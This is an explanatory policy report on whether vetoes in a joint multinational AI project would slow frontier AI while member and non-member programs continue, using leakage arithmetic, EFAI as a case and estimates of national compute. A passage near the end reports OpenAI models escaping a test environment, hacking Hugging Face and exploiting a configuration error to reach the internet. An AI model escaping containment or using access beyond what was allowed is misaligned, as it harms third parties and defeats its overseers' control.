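# Whether vetoes inside a joint AI project slow AI while national programs continue outside

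## What is a joint AI project, and what would a veto in it block?

A joint AI project is a venture in which several governments fund, own and oversee the development of advanced AI. Some proposals would give members a veto, meaning that one member, or a group large enough to deny the required majority, could stop a decision. The decision is usually whether to start training a new and more capable model. A government that thought the training unsafe could block it even if its partners wanted to proceed. No joint AI project with this kind of veto appears to exist, so an account of how one would work has to draw on the proposals, the arithmetic of voting and the most similar ventures.

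Such a veto can block only the project's own work. A member may also have a national program, meaning frontier AI work on its territory outside the joint project, whether by the state or by its companies. The definition has to include companies because they build today's most capable models.

### Training runs and their size

An AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train it, developers feed it text or other data in small pieces called tokens, which for text are roughly fragments of words. At each step, the model predicts what comes next, and software compares the prediction with the real data and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The whole computation is called a training run, and it can occupy thousands of specialised chips for months. A frontier training run is one that produces a model at or beyond the most capable level yet reached.

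Developers and regulators measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations in it, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). This total stays much the same whichever chips a developer uses and however many run at once. Days and chip counts are less reliable measures, because a new chip does in an hour what an old one does in several, and a developer can use more chips for less time. A developer can also calculate the FLOP total before the run begins, so anyone voting on the run can know its size beforehand.

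The European Commission has chosen a consortium called EUROPA, led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an openly available model of more than 400 billion parameters, The Brussels Times reported in *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation*. For a model that uses all its parameters on every token, a common rule of thumb estimates training compute in FLOP as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. If EUROPA's model is of this kind and trains on 15 trillion tokens, a figure assumed here for illustration, the run would take about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Ten thousand chips would need about 104 days if each delivered 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a cautious figure for recent hardware.

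The number of operations used in training, measured in FLOP, is a rough guide to how dangerous a model will be. Better training methods can produce the same ability with fewer operations, and developers can improve a model a good deal after the main training run. But the size of that run is one of the few things anyone can know about a model before it exists.

If members veto a training run, the model is never made, so nobody can steal it or use it inside the project. If they let the run finish and then veto the release, the project has a finished model. Its staff can use the model, perhaps to speed up the next round of research, and members can release it within days if they later vote to. A veto over training therefore blocks much more, but members must decide with less information. Before a run, they have only forecasts based on smaller models and the run's planned size, whereas before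 a release they can test the model itself. A project could also pause the run at agreed points, test what it has produced so far, and vote on whether to continue.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a shared "start switch" for large computations, with digital votes and vetoes over how much computing power a developer may use. It presents the idea as speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios. It also notes that voters would need to know the relevant features of a computation, some of which may be commercial secrets. A zero-knowledge proof might get around this by showing cryptographically that a claim is true (for example, that a computation stays below a certain size) without disclosing the data behind it.

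Even a veto that always stopped a training run from starting would leave the knowledge behind the run intact. After a blocked vote, the researchers still know how they meant to train the model, and their code and data still exist. They lack a place with enough chips where nobody can block them. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), a paper on veto power in AI governance, draws the same lesson by analogy from nuclear non-proliferation rules, which restrict uranium enrichment but not uranium chemistry, and from export controls, which restrict transfers but not publication.

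### How a member comes to hold a veto

The simplest source of a veto is a unanimity rule. If every member must agree before a training run starts, any member can stop it, and each new member adds another government that can do so. A treaty can also grant a veto explicitly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would let each member of the Executive Council veto decisions of the technical body that maintains the limits on AI research, development and deployment.

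A veto preserves whatever happens when members decide nothing. Where a technical body adjusts limits, a veto over its decisions can block a stricter limit as well as a looser one. A veto can stop training in a joint project only if no run may start without approval. If runs go ahead unless the members vote to halt them, a minority could use a veto only to keep a run going, and a cautious member would have to find a majority to stop it.

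A voting rule can also create a veto without including an explicit one. Suppose seven members have one vote each and a run needs five votes. If three refuse, at most four votes remain and the run fails, but if only two refuse, it can still go ahead. The blocking minority, the smallest group that can stop the decision, is therefore three. In general, where a decision needs *k* of *n* votes, blocking it takes *n* − *k* + 1. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which considers such votes for updating rules inside AI chips, gives the number as *n* − *k*, which is one vote short. The error would matter in a negotiation over unequal votes. If a decision needs 75 of 100 votes, the paper's formula implies that a member with 25 can block it alone, when that member would actually need a partner to reach 26.

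According to the same paper, major states are unlikely to accept a plain supermajority. A state that could not block a vote alone would risk the others passing rules that hurt it, such as one that slows down the type of chip it mainly uses or one meant to force it to share its technology. Major states would therefore have a strong incentive to bargain for a *de facto* right of approval. The argument is about chip rules, but the same motive applies to a joint AI project, where the members that insisted most on a veto would probably be the ones with the strongest AI industries at home.

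### An extra laboratory or the only one

Writers often call the joint project a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Readers can infer little from the name about what a veto would do. In *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025), RAND found numerous overlapping and competing descriptions of what such a body would be for, and drew five concepts from them. For any of these concepts, the effect of a veto depends mainly on whether frontier work continues elsewhere.

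Some plans for a joint AI project would add a laboratory to those that already exist. The core idea of the Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* is to bring leading researchers together, with ample resources and freedom, to build AI systems that people can trust. That idea doesn't require anyone else to stop, so a veto by the laboratory's members would block its own training run but not those of its competitors.

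Other plans would make the joint project the only place where anyone builds frontier AI. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), proposals for an international project to manage the risks of advanced AI generally require all frontier development to happen inside it. (Forethought's own preferred design, modelled on the satellite organisation Intelsat, would leave daily control to the United States and give other countries influence over a small number of decisions.) On paper, a training run blocked in an exclusive project could not be done elsewhere. In practice, that depends on the promises that make the project exclusive and on whether members keep them.

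### The European Future AI Initiative

The nearest existing venture, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), is of the first type. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the European Commission in Paris on 2 December 2026. The French presidency's announcement, *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), describes its purpose as research that is too long-term for venture capital alone and needs more computing power than university laboratories have.

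The first phase is to provide more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the American chipmaker AMD and Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of the German Schwarz group, have pledged €800 million over five years. Libnanews reports that part of this will come as computing time and engineering help, and the founders have not announced how much cash the laboratory will receive. The seven states plan to add 100 million hours a year on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used for most AI training, also for five years.

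That many hours equals about 11,400 processors running day and night. At the chip speed assumed above, they would provide 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year, enough for four runs of the size worked out for EUROPA. In practice the laboratory would manage fewer runs, because it will divide the hours among many projects and because, as Libnanews also points out, a large run needs thousands of processors in one place. Libnanews adds that the founders have not named the sites or said how many hours each state will give.

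It is uncertain whether EFAI will train frontier models. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes it as a joint laboratory for training them, but the Élysée emphasises research beyond large language models, and Libnanews lists models of the physical world, new learning methods and simulation. EFAI may also lack the money. *Frontier AI initiative*, a Centre for Future Generations paper on a Franco-German plan that appears to be EFAI's forerunner, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to carry out frontier training from 2027. The private pledge to EFAI averages €160 million a year. With funding on that scale, a veto over EFAI's training runs would delay some research but have little effect on progress at the frontier.

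EFAI is to have two bodies. The states are preparing a European digital infrastructure consortium (EDIC) to pool the public computing time. An EDIC is a legal form for joint projects of at least three EU members. The laboratory will be a separate non-profit company with the consortium as its shareholder. Libnanews reports that the laboratory will hire the researchers, choose the projects and allocate the computing time. *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*, in the Polish newspaper Super Express, also describes a consortium and a separate operating body, open to further states. Work is due to start in the second quarter of 2027.

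The founders appear to have published no voting rule for EFAI, no veto over its research and no limit on what its members may do at home. The consortium does not exist yet, so its voting rules may still be under negotiation. For now the only firm guide is the general law on EDICs, Decision (EU) 2022/2481. Under that law, an assembly of members makes the decisions, including on the budget. Member states that contribute money or other resources can vote, but observers cannot.

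The Commission takes part in the assembly without a vote, but it can veto some decisions. If a centrally managed EU program helps pay for the project, the Commission may block assembly decisions that relate only to actions funded by that program. In EFAI, the Commission could therefore veto a training run only if the assembly decided on the run and EU money helped pay for it. The plan leaves the choice of projects to the laboratory, and it is unclear whether a grant of EU computing time would count as EU funding. A member could in any case finance the same run from its own budget, because the articles on EDICs do not limit members' own programs.

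Outsiders may never learn how large a majority EFAI's members need to adopt a decision. Each EDIC must set out voting rights in its statutes, but the law requires publication of only a few parts of them, such as the name, seat, duration and liability rules. For example, the public can read on EUR-Lex that the Digital Commons EDIC, an existing consortium with its seat in Paris, will last until its assembly decides to wind it up. An assembly must publish its decisions within 15 days of adopting them, but a proposal blocked by a minority is never adopted, so a veto could well pass unnoticed.

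Much AI work in the seven states goes on outside EFAI. EUROPA comes from a separate Commission competition. On the day EFAI was launched, the French developer Mistral AI and the Dutch company ASML, which makes chip-manufacturing machines, committed to building up European computing capacity for advanced models, HotNews.ro reported in *„Urgența” situației cu care se confruntă europenii în fața SUA*. Five of the seven governments (Germany, Italy, Finland, France and Poland) support bids for "AI gigafactories", large data centres that the EU will help to finance, according to Antena 3's *UE a lansat finanțarea de 30 de miliarde de euro*. The biggest may hold 100,000 chips, and one that size running all year would supply nearly nine times the computing hours that the seven states plan to give EFAI.

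None of this breaks a promise, since EFAI's founders set out to add a laboratory and no known rule requires the members to stop anything. But it shows how much work could continue despite a veto. Any joint project would have to settle who else may carry out a training run that its members have blocked.

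## When does blocking a joint training run slow AI overall?

Blocking a training run slows AI only if nobody else does the same work in the meantime. Governments face this concern whenever they consider restraining their own companies. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes it as the fear that a country that restrains its own industry will lose its technological lead to a foreign program. The problem is worse in a joint AI project, because the rival that continues may be another member that helped plan the blocked run.

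### The leakage argument

Leakage is the share of a delay inside the project that disappears because someone does the same work outside it. The argument that vetoes leak has four premises:

1. A veto stops a training run inside the joint project and nowhere else.
2. At least one capable developer outside the project is free to continue, and it is some number of months behind.
3. That developer keeps the pace it would have kept without the veto.
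4. What matters is the date on which anyone first builds a system of a given ability, whoever builds it.

If all four hold, a veto can postpone that date only until the outside developer gets there.

The important quantity is the project's lead, meaning the time by which it is ahead of the best developer free to continue outside it. Suppose the project would have reached some level of ability on a certain date and the outside developer would have reached it *L* months later. A block of *B* months moves the project's date back by *B*. The world then sees the new system either *B* months late, from the project, or *L* months late, from the outsider, whichever comes first. The delay to the frontier, *D*, is therefore:

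*D* = the smaller of *B* and *L*, or zero if the project has no lead

leakage = 1 − *D*/*B*

This formula is a simplification worked out here, not a result from the literature, and some of its premises are doubtful. But it shows how much depends on the lead. Take a block of 12 months:

| Project's lead before the block | Delay to the frontier | Leakage | Project's position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
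| 4 months | 4 months | 67% | 8 months behind |
| None | 0 months | 100% | 12 months behind |
| 18 months | 12 months | 0% | 6 months ahead |

If a veto blocks a training run for 12 months and the project has a 4-month lead, the outside developer reaches the blocked level in month 4, and the veto holds back only the project for the other 8 months. With no lead, the veto does not slow the frontier. With an 18-month lead, the block ends before any outsider catches up, so the veto slows the frontier for the full 12 months.

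The leakage percentage can mislead when read alone, because it depends on the length of the block as well as on the lead. If a project has a 4-month lead, blocking a run for 3 months causes no leakage, while blocking it for 24 months causes 83% leakage. Yet the longer block delays the frontier more, by 4 months rather than 3. The number of months the frontier is delayed is therefore a better guide for a member deciding how to vote.

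### Repeated vetoes use up the same lead

The last column of the table matters when members veto more than once. A project that starts 18 months ahead has a 6-month lead left after its first 12-month block. A second 12-month block delays the frontier by those 6 months, and a third doesn't delay it at all. In total, members have stopped their own project for 36 months and slowed AI by 18.

Splitting the blocks into shorter ones doesn't change the total possible delay. If outsiders keep their pace, they reach each level of ability on the same date however the project arranges its pauses, so all the vetoes together cannot delay any level by more than the project's initial lead. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models a single country regulating its leading laboratory, treats the lead in the same way. The regulator cannot let any milestone arrive more than a fixed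 number of months late, because a rival could overtake the laboratory at any of them. A cautious member therefore has a reason to save its veto, since each month of delay it forces on a fairly harmless model is a month it cannot use when the project reaches a dangerous one.

A joint project might regain its lead between vetoes by training faster. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes that the project fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, so that it is far enough ahead to go slowly at crucial points. The paper acknowledges that this would accelerate AI development but describes the trade-off as worthwhile. If a project pulls 12 months ahead this way and its members then block it for 12 months, the new system arrives at about the time outsiders would have built it anyway. Members gain some choice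 over which stages go slowly, but AI overall arrives no later than it would have without the project.

### Members and non-members

The best developer free to continue may well be in a member state. Suppose the best national program in a member state is 1 month behind the project and the best developer in a non-member state is 7 months behind. If members can continue their national programs during a 12-month block, the block delays the frontier by 1 month and leakage is 92%.

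Now suppose every member makes a parallel commitment, a promise not to do frontier AI work outside the joint project, or to do it only with the project's consent. If all of them keep it, the nearest developer free to continue is the non-member. The maximum delay rises from 1 month to 7, and leakage from a 12-month block falls to 42%. (Seven months is also roughly the gap that Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes between American and Chinese models.) No promise among members can lengthen the delay further, because the non-member isn't bound by it.

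Some of these promises matter more than others. If a member that is 1 month behind breaks its promise, the limit falls back to 1 month, even if all the others comply. A member whose best developer is 10 months behind can break its promise without affecting the delay, because the non-member would catch up first. A project with these figures would need binding commitments mainly from members whose own programs are less than 7 months behind it, and those members also have the most to give up.

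For a veto to slow AI overall by more than 7 months, members would have to persuade non-members to stop as well. Forethought's draft treaty sets a training-compute threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP, about 28 times the EUROPA run estimated earlier. Non-members that verifiably stay below it, or train above it only with the project's permission, would receive a fraction of the project's profits and access to some of its models. The project would exclude the rest from AI-related trade. If this persuaded the developer 7 months behind to stop, the maximum delay would rise to however far behind the next developer is.

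### Carbon leakage, and why the comparison misleads

Climate economists have studied a similar problem, carbon leakage, for decades. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) defines it as a change in emissions outside a country or region caused by a climate policy inside it. For example, a carbon price in Europe makes European steel more expensive, so some production may move to countries without a carbon price. Economists measure leakage by dividing the rise in emissions outside by the cut inside. If a group of countries cuts 100 tonnes and emissions elsewhere rise by 14, leakage is 14%.

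Branger and Quirion (2013), in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?*, collected 310 estimates from 25 modelling studies and found the same average for policies without a tax on the carbon content of imports. Most estimates for those policies lay between 5% and 25%, and the full range was 2% to 41%. With such a tax, the average was 6%. Chen and colleagues, who looked only at emissions trading, found a much wider spread in the 25 modelling studies they reviewed, from −8% to 90%, with a mean of 27%. The two reviews' averages aren't strictly comparable, partly because the newer review includes some policies with measures against leakage.

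All of these figures come from models. Evidence from schemes already in operation is less consistent. Branger and Quirion reported that studies of past data had so far found no leakage. Chen and colleagues found signs of it in some areas, such as investment moving out of the EU, and mixed results for trade in goods.

There is no reason to expect leakage in AI to be anything like the 27% figure for emissions, because emissions and AI capabilities combine differently. If it were 27%, a 12-month block would still slow AI by almost 9 months.

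Carbon dioxide emissions add up, and Branger and Quirion point out that it makes no difference to the climate where a tonne comes from. Every tonne that is cut and not replaced elsewhere is therefore a gain, and partial leakage leaves most of a cut intact. The AI frontier, by contrast, depends only on the most capable developer. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competing developers and defines the frontier as the higher of their capabilities. If one developer stops when the other is already level with it, the frontier doesn't slow down at all.

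*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) gave economists names for this difference. It compared several ways in which individual efforts combine into a public good, a benefit that everyone shares once it exists. Usually the efforts add up. Under a "weakest-link" rule, everyone gets only as much as the smallest contribution. Under a "best-shot" rule, only the largest contribution counts.

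The economist Barrett applied similar categories to relations between states in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). In a review, Anomaly (2009) describes a system for deflecting an asteroid as a "single best effort" because one capable country can build it for everybody. Slowing climate change is an "aggregate effort", which Anomaly notes can succeed without Monaco or Montenegro because they emit so little. AI development is closer to the asteroid case. If Monaco had a developer as advanced as the joint project, that developer could undo the slowdown from a veto that every other country supported.

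If the most advanced developer sets the AI frontier, holding it back is a weakest-link problem, and the result depends on the country least willing to wait. Hirshleifer notes that the weakest-link rule tends to arise where each person has a veto over the total. In a joint project that requires unanimity, the most reluctant member can block a training run, but whether the world gets such a model still depends on the most eager developer outside the project.

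This also changes the value of a new participant. Across the climate models, Chen and colleagues found that each additional 10% of world emissions covered by a scheme lowers estimated leakage by nearly 5 percentage points, so almost any large emitter is worth recruiting. Suppose instead that three AI developers outside a joint project are 7, 9 and 20 months behind it. Recruiting only the country of the developer 9 months behind adds nothing to the greatest possible delay. Recruiting only the country of the developer 7 months behind adds 2 months, and recruiting both countries adds 13.

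### Do outsiders keep their pace?

The idea of negative leakage carries over better from the climate literature to AI. Chen and colleagues explain that leakage can be negative when clean technology developed under a carbon price spreads abroad and lowers emissions there too. AI knowledge also spreads, so if outsiders learn a good deal from the leading project, stopping that project slows them too.

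Gan models this with a leader and a follower. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning what it learns from the leader. Diffusion closes about 11% of the remaining gap each month, so the follower slows down as the gap narrows and there is less to learn. In the main scenario, a project with a 6-month lead could block itself for 12 months before the follower caught up, twice as long as its lead suggests.

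The 12-month catch-up time is an assumption, though. Gan took both it and the 6-month lag from judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose the strength of diffusion to fit them. The estimate that diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from that fit, and nobody has measured the actual share.

In a variation on the scenario, the follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still 6 months behind. It catches up in 4.4 months rather than 6, because it has more chips than the leader had at the same stage. A strong national program inside a joint project would look more like this follower than like the one that depends on copying. So the formula may be too pessimistic about non-members with few chips and too optimistic about well-equipped members.

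Outsiders also continue to learn from a blocked project if it stops training but keeps publishing its research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a model of competing laboratories, makes the related point that published safety research also reaches foreign rivals. Keeping the research secret would do little to slow the members' own programs, since their researchers may work inside the project.

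Outsiders might also slow down by choice. In the same model, when one laboratory cuts its research to the level that would be best if all laboratories cut together, its rivals slow down only partway. Their response depends on how the market divides the prize for finishing early, and it may not reinforce the first laboratory's restraint. A partial slowdown would still lengthen the delay somewhat, but members could hardly count on it.

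Fudenberg and Koh describe a case in which the limit on repeated vetoes does not hold. In their model, two firms each earn more when ahead, but a disaster would end both firms' profits. The risk of disaster depends on how far the leading firm has gone past a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety research progresses. In the "pacing equilibrium", the leader goes as far past the threshold as it thinks worthwhile, then waits while the other firm races to catch up. Once they are level, both pause, provided they are not too far past the threshold. The frontier can then stand still for longer than the initial lead, because the outsider has its own reasons to stop.

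This outcome can occur only when the risk is high enough. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium of this kind, and at intermediate levels either racing or pacing can occur. The firms in the model also agree on the size of the risk. But a government usually vetoes a run because it is more worried than others, and an outsider that sees little danger has no such reason to wait. Fudenberg and Koh suggest only that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

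Their paper also considers developers that can hide new capabilities for a time, and finds that pacing is then harder to sustain. Hidden progress would also make any vote in a joint project harder. Members can compare the project's models with those that outsiders have released, but an outside developer may already have a better model it hasn't released. In that case the project's lead is shorter than members think, and so is the delay they would get by blocking a run.

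### A 12-month block may cost the project less than 12 months

The formula also assumes that a one-year block delays the project by a year. This may overstate the delay even if the project has no competitors. Finke points out that a limit on computing power doesn't stop progress, because training data and algorithms keep improving. After a veto on one large run, the project's researchers could spend the time finding better methods and testing them on smaller models.

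The project may also go on acquiring chips. In the scenario of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*| computing power doubles every 6 months and the speed of research doubles every year. A laboratory working without interruption takes 18 months to get from an AI that automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. If it stops for the first 12 months and then returns to its usual effort, it starts at twice the original speed and finishes around month 23. The year's pause has cost it about 5 months. If the pause begins in month 12, when there is less work left on which to make up time, it costs about 9. (Both results are calculations made here from the paper's assumptions.)

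For the block to delay the project by the full year, members would also have to keep the project slow after the block ends. Gan shows that this need not waste the new chips. A laboratory that starts a year late can follow its original schedule, exactly a year behind, with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety research or for customers. A veto on a single run doesn't impose this slower pace, so it would need to come with a rule about how fast the project may go afterward.

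### Is the outside run a true substitute?

An outsider's model replaces the blocked one only if it has the abilities that made members object. If members blocked a run because the model might automate AI research, a company outside the project could train a model of the same size for another purpose without bringing that automation closer. Under Forethought's draft treaty, which uses this distinction, members could train models above the threshold outside the project if the project approved and could check that they were not giving the model the ability to meaningfully automate AI research.

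A joint project's lead over its competitors may differ from one ability to another. It could be 10 months ahead in writing software but level with them in biology. A 12-month veto meant to delay AI that can design dangerous viruses would not delay it, while the same veto might delay automated programming by 10 months. Before voting, members would need to know which ability concerned them and who else was close to it. They could not learn this from the sizes of training runs, which are only a rough guide to ability.

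### Does the total amount of development matter?

So far the measure has been the date of the first system. That fits a danger that comes with the most advanced model, whoever owns it. Other dangers may grow with the number of developers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models a catastrophe that can start at any laboratory and ruins all of them. If each laboratory carries a fixed risk, adding laboratories raises the total risk in the cases the paper calculates, even though each may then put a smaller share of its resources into research.

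A veto could then help even when leakage is 100%. If two equally advanced developers each had a 1% chance per month of causing a catastrophe, the combined risk over a year would be about 21%. A veto that entirely removed the joint project's share would cut this to about 11%, even with the other developer advancing the frontier as fast as before. The real reduction would be smaller because the project would still have its existing models, which Fudenberg and Koh note can continue to create risk during a pause. In their model, risk depends only on the more advanced developer, so stopping one of two equals would not change it. The better assumption probably depends on the danger. Each developer adds its own risk of an accident during training, but the danger from AI that can design a new weapon begins as soon as any developer builds it.

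Where harm grows with the total number of models in use, as it may with fraud, a veto works more like a cut in carbon emissions. Blocking one of five similar models reduces the total by up to a fifth, minus whatever the other four developers add in response.

A veto can also look worse when all programs are counted together. In the scenario in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock*, some rules, such as a monthly ceiling on risk, lower the leading country's own risk of catastrophe but raise the world's risk while its rival races on. These rules slow the leader mainly in the late stages, when the follower can catch up, so that two very advanced programs run side by side. Gan contrasts them with rules that reserve part of a laboratory's computing power for customers and safety research, which spread the delay over the whole period. The numbers are illustrative, but a veto would probably also cause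 delay mainly in the late stages, because members have most reason to block a run once the models have begun to alarm them.

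## Which members could carry on at home, and how soon?

Of the possible members of a joint AI project, only the United States could repeat a blocked frontier training run at home almost at once. American developers have built every frontier model since 2023, according to Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. China could probably repeat the run some months later. No other country has shown that it could do so alone.

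### Where the chips are

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. The first two figures match Epoch AI's data on large clusters of chips in May 2025. Epoch AI's newer *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026) estimates that since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. This estimate uses customs records, so the lower figures don't necessarily mean either share has fallen.

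How much more computing power the United States has than China depends on what one counts. Epoch's newer shares, which are by location, imply a ratio of about 7 to 1. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts it at roughly 16 to 1. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which counts chips by owner, puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025.

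Smuggling makes China's share even harder to estimate. Epoch AI is 90% confident that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025 (the H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit). The median estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's total. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up most of the total. Members of a joint project could therefore be badly wrong about how much China could do alone.

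A training run needs only a small part of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world total at around 20 million H100 equivalents. The threshold in Forethought's draft treaty is a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. At the chip speed assumed earlier for EUROPA, a million chips could complete a run of that size in about 29 days. A hundred thousand chips, the number planned for the largest European gigafactories, would need about 290 days. With the computing hours that states plan to give EFAI, the run would take about seven years.

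### How far behind the others are

The delay from a veto depends on the project's lead over outside programs, so how far behind those programs are matters more than their share of chips. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. 80,000 Hours gives a recent figure of six and a half months. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a better model's answers) may widen the gap to as much as nine months.

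Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds instead that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has almost closed. It also warns that AI is improving faster than the tests meant to measure it. Two models can both score near the maximum on a test even when one is months ahead of the other, so the estimates in months are probably a better guide.

Even those estimates are rough. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that developers release models only every few weeks or months, so the measured gap depends on which releases one compares. A seven-month gap also means only that Chinese models are now as good as American ones were seven months ago. China might need longer than seven months to match the model a blocked run would have produced, especially with fewer chips and no newer American model to copy.

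Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could extend their lead over China to 12 to 24 months by closing loopholes in export controls and stopping distillation, though it competes with Chinese developers and would gain from both measures. If Anthropic is right, a project that bound American companies and left China outside could slow the frontier by up to two years instead of about seven months.

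Countries without a leading developer can download open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters (the weights). Since January 2026, the best of these have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry finds a longer lag for cybersecurity. A downloaded model gives a state a good starting point, but to repeat a blocked training run, the state would still have to train a model better than any open-weight model.

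### Three groups of members

Only the United States could repeat a blocked training run immediately. Its companies have the chips and staff and already train frontier models.

China could carry on at home after a build-up. It has experienced developers, but its largest AI data centres are small by American standards. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, notes that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but argues that this can't make up for its shortage of advanced chips and memory.

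New data centres can be built quickly when the chips are available. Finke reports that the fastest frontier data centre so far took around 4 months to build, and that the fastest planned gigawatt site will take 12 months. A gigawatt is about the power output of a large nuclear reactor. These are the fastest cases, so a state with less experience would probably need longer.

None of the remaining countries could currently repeat the run alone. Abecassis and colleagues argue that no middle power could sustain a frontier program alone without something like a wartime economy. Several together might sustain one after a build-up.

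These differences determine what a block achieves. Suppose that in the earlier example the developer 1 month behind the project is American and the one 7 months behind is Chinese, and that the best developer anywhere else is 24 months behind. (The Chinese figure is Epoch's average, and the other two are assumptions.) Members then block a run for 12 months:

| Countries where work also stops | Best developer free to continue | Delay to the frontier |
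|---|---|---|
| None, or all except the United States | American | 1 month |
| United States | Chinese | 7 months |
| United States and China | One in another country | 12 months |

Stopping work in every middle power adds nothing in any of these cases. It would matter if a longer block also bound the United States and China, because the middle powers could overtake the project after 24 months. If the United States stayed out of the project, the project would probably have no lead, so its vetoes would not slow the frontier.

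Governments may also misjudge how large a lead they need. Qian quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's. In Washington, Qian asked people who wanted a larger lead how large it would have to be, and none had a clear answer. A government that thinks no lead is large enough will be reluctant to let a veto bind its companies.

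### Why companies are enough

Private companies can undo a veto without a government program. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If Washington voted to block a run inside a joint project and did nothing else, American companies could carry out a similar run with their own money. Washington would not have broken a promise unless it had agreed to restrain them. The same would be true if another member vetoed a run that Washington wanted.

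A company without enough chips of its own may be able to rent more, since frontier developers use less than half of the world's AI computing power.

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 illustrate this within a single company. In July its models escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported the first pause on 18 August. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the pause covered reinforcement learning for models meant for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and software rewards its successes. OpenAI then resumed some smaller runs but kept its largest planned one on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026).

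The second pause came after a research model exploited a configuration error in September and reached the internet. OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models and resumed it 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. In late October, BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the company had confirmed training was under way again, now without internet access.

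During those 11 days, two competitors introduced new models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September (Reuters, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026), and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, initially with restricted access (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, 2026).

Both companies must have done most of the training for these models before OpenAI stopped. The releases show that others carried on, but give no reason to think the pause sped them up. Not every competitor continued as before. On 31 August, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

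The pauses were voluntary and short, so they can't show how competitors would respond to a year-long veto. They were still a burden for OpenAI, which said in August that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

### What a middle power would need

A middle power that wanted to continue after a veto would have to build most of a frontier program from scratch. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), a response to the American government's suspension of Claude Fable 5, sets out what this would take. Leicht argues that if frontier AI brings a decisive economic and military advantage, and allies can't rely on access to American models, a country needs its own frontier model, however much it costs.

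Abecassis and colleagues reproduce projections of that cost:

| Year | Leading training run | Leading computing cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

To stay at the frontier, a program has to pay every year for new training runs, larger clusters, research staff and experiments. Leicht concludes that no government could fund this alone and that capital markets in the middle powers are too shallow to fund it instead.

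A coalition would therefore have to share the cost and withstand American pressure over trade and security. Leicht thinks the most likely founders are the EU, Canada and Australia. The EU has the largest economy of the three but lacks a frontier laboratory and the chips to train a frontier model. Britain, Japan and South Korea could contribute talent and semiconductor expertise, but their ties to the United States make Leicht doubt that they would reliably join. Washington could also offer individual members data centres or exemptions from export controls in return for leaving.

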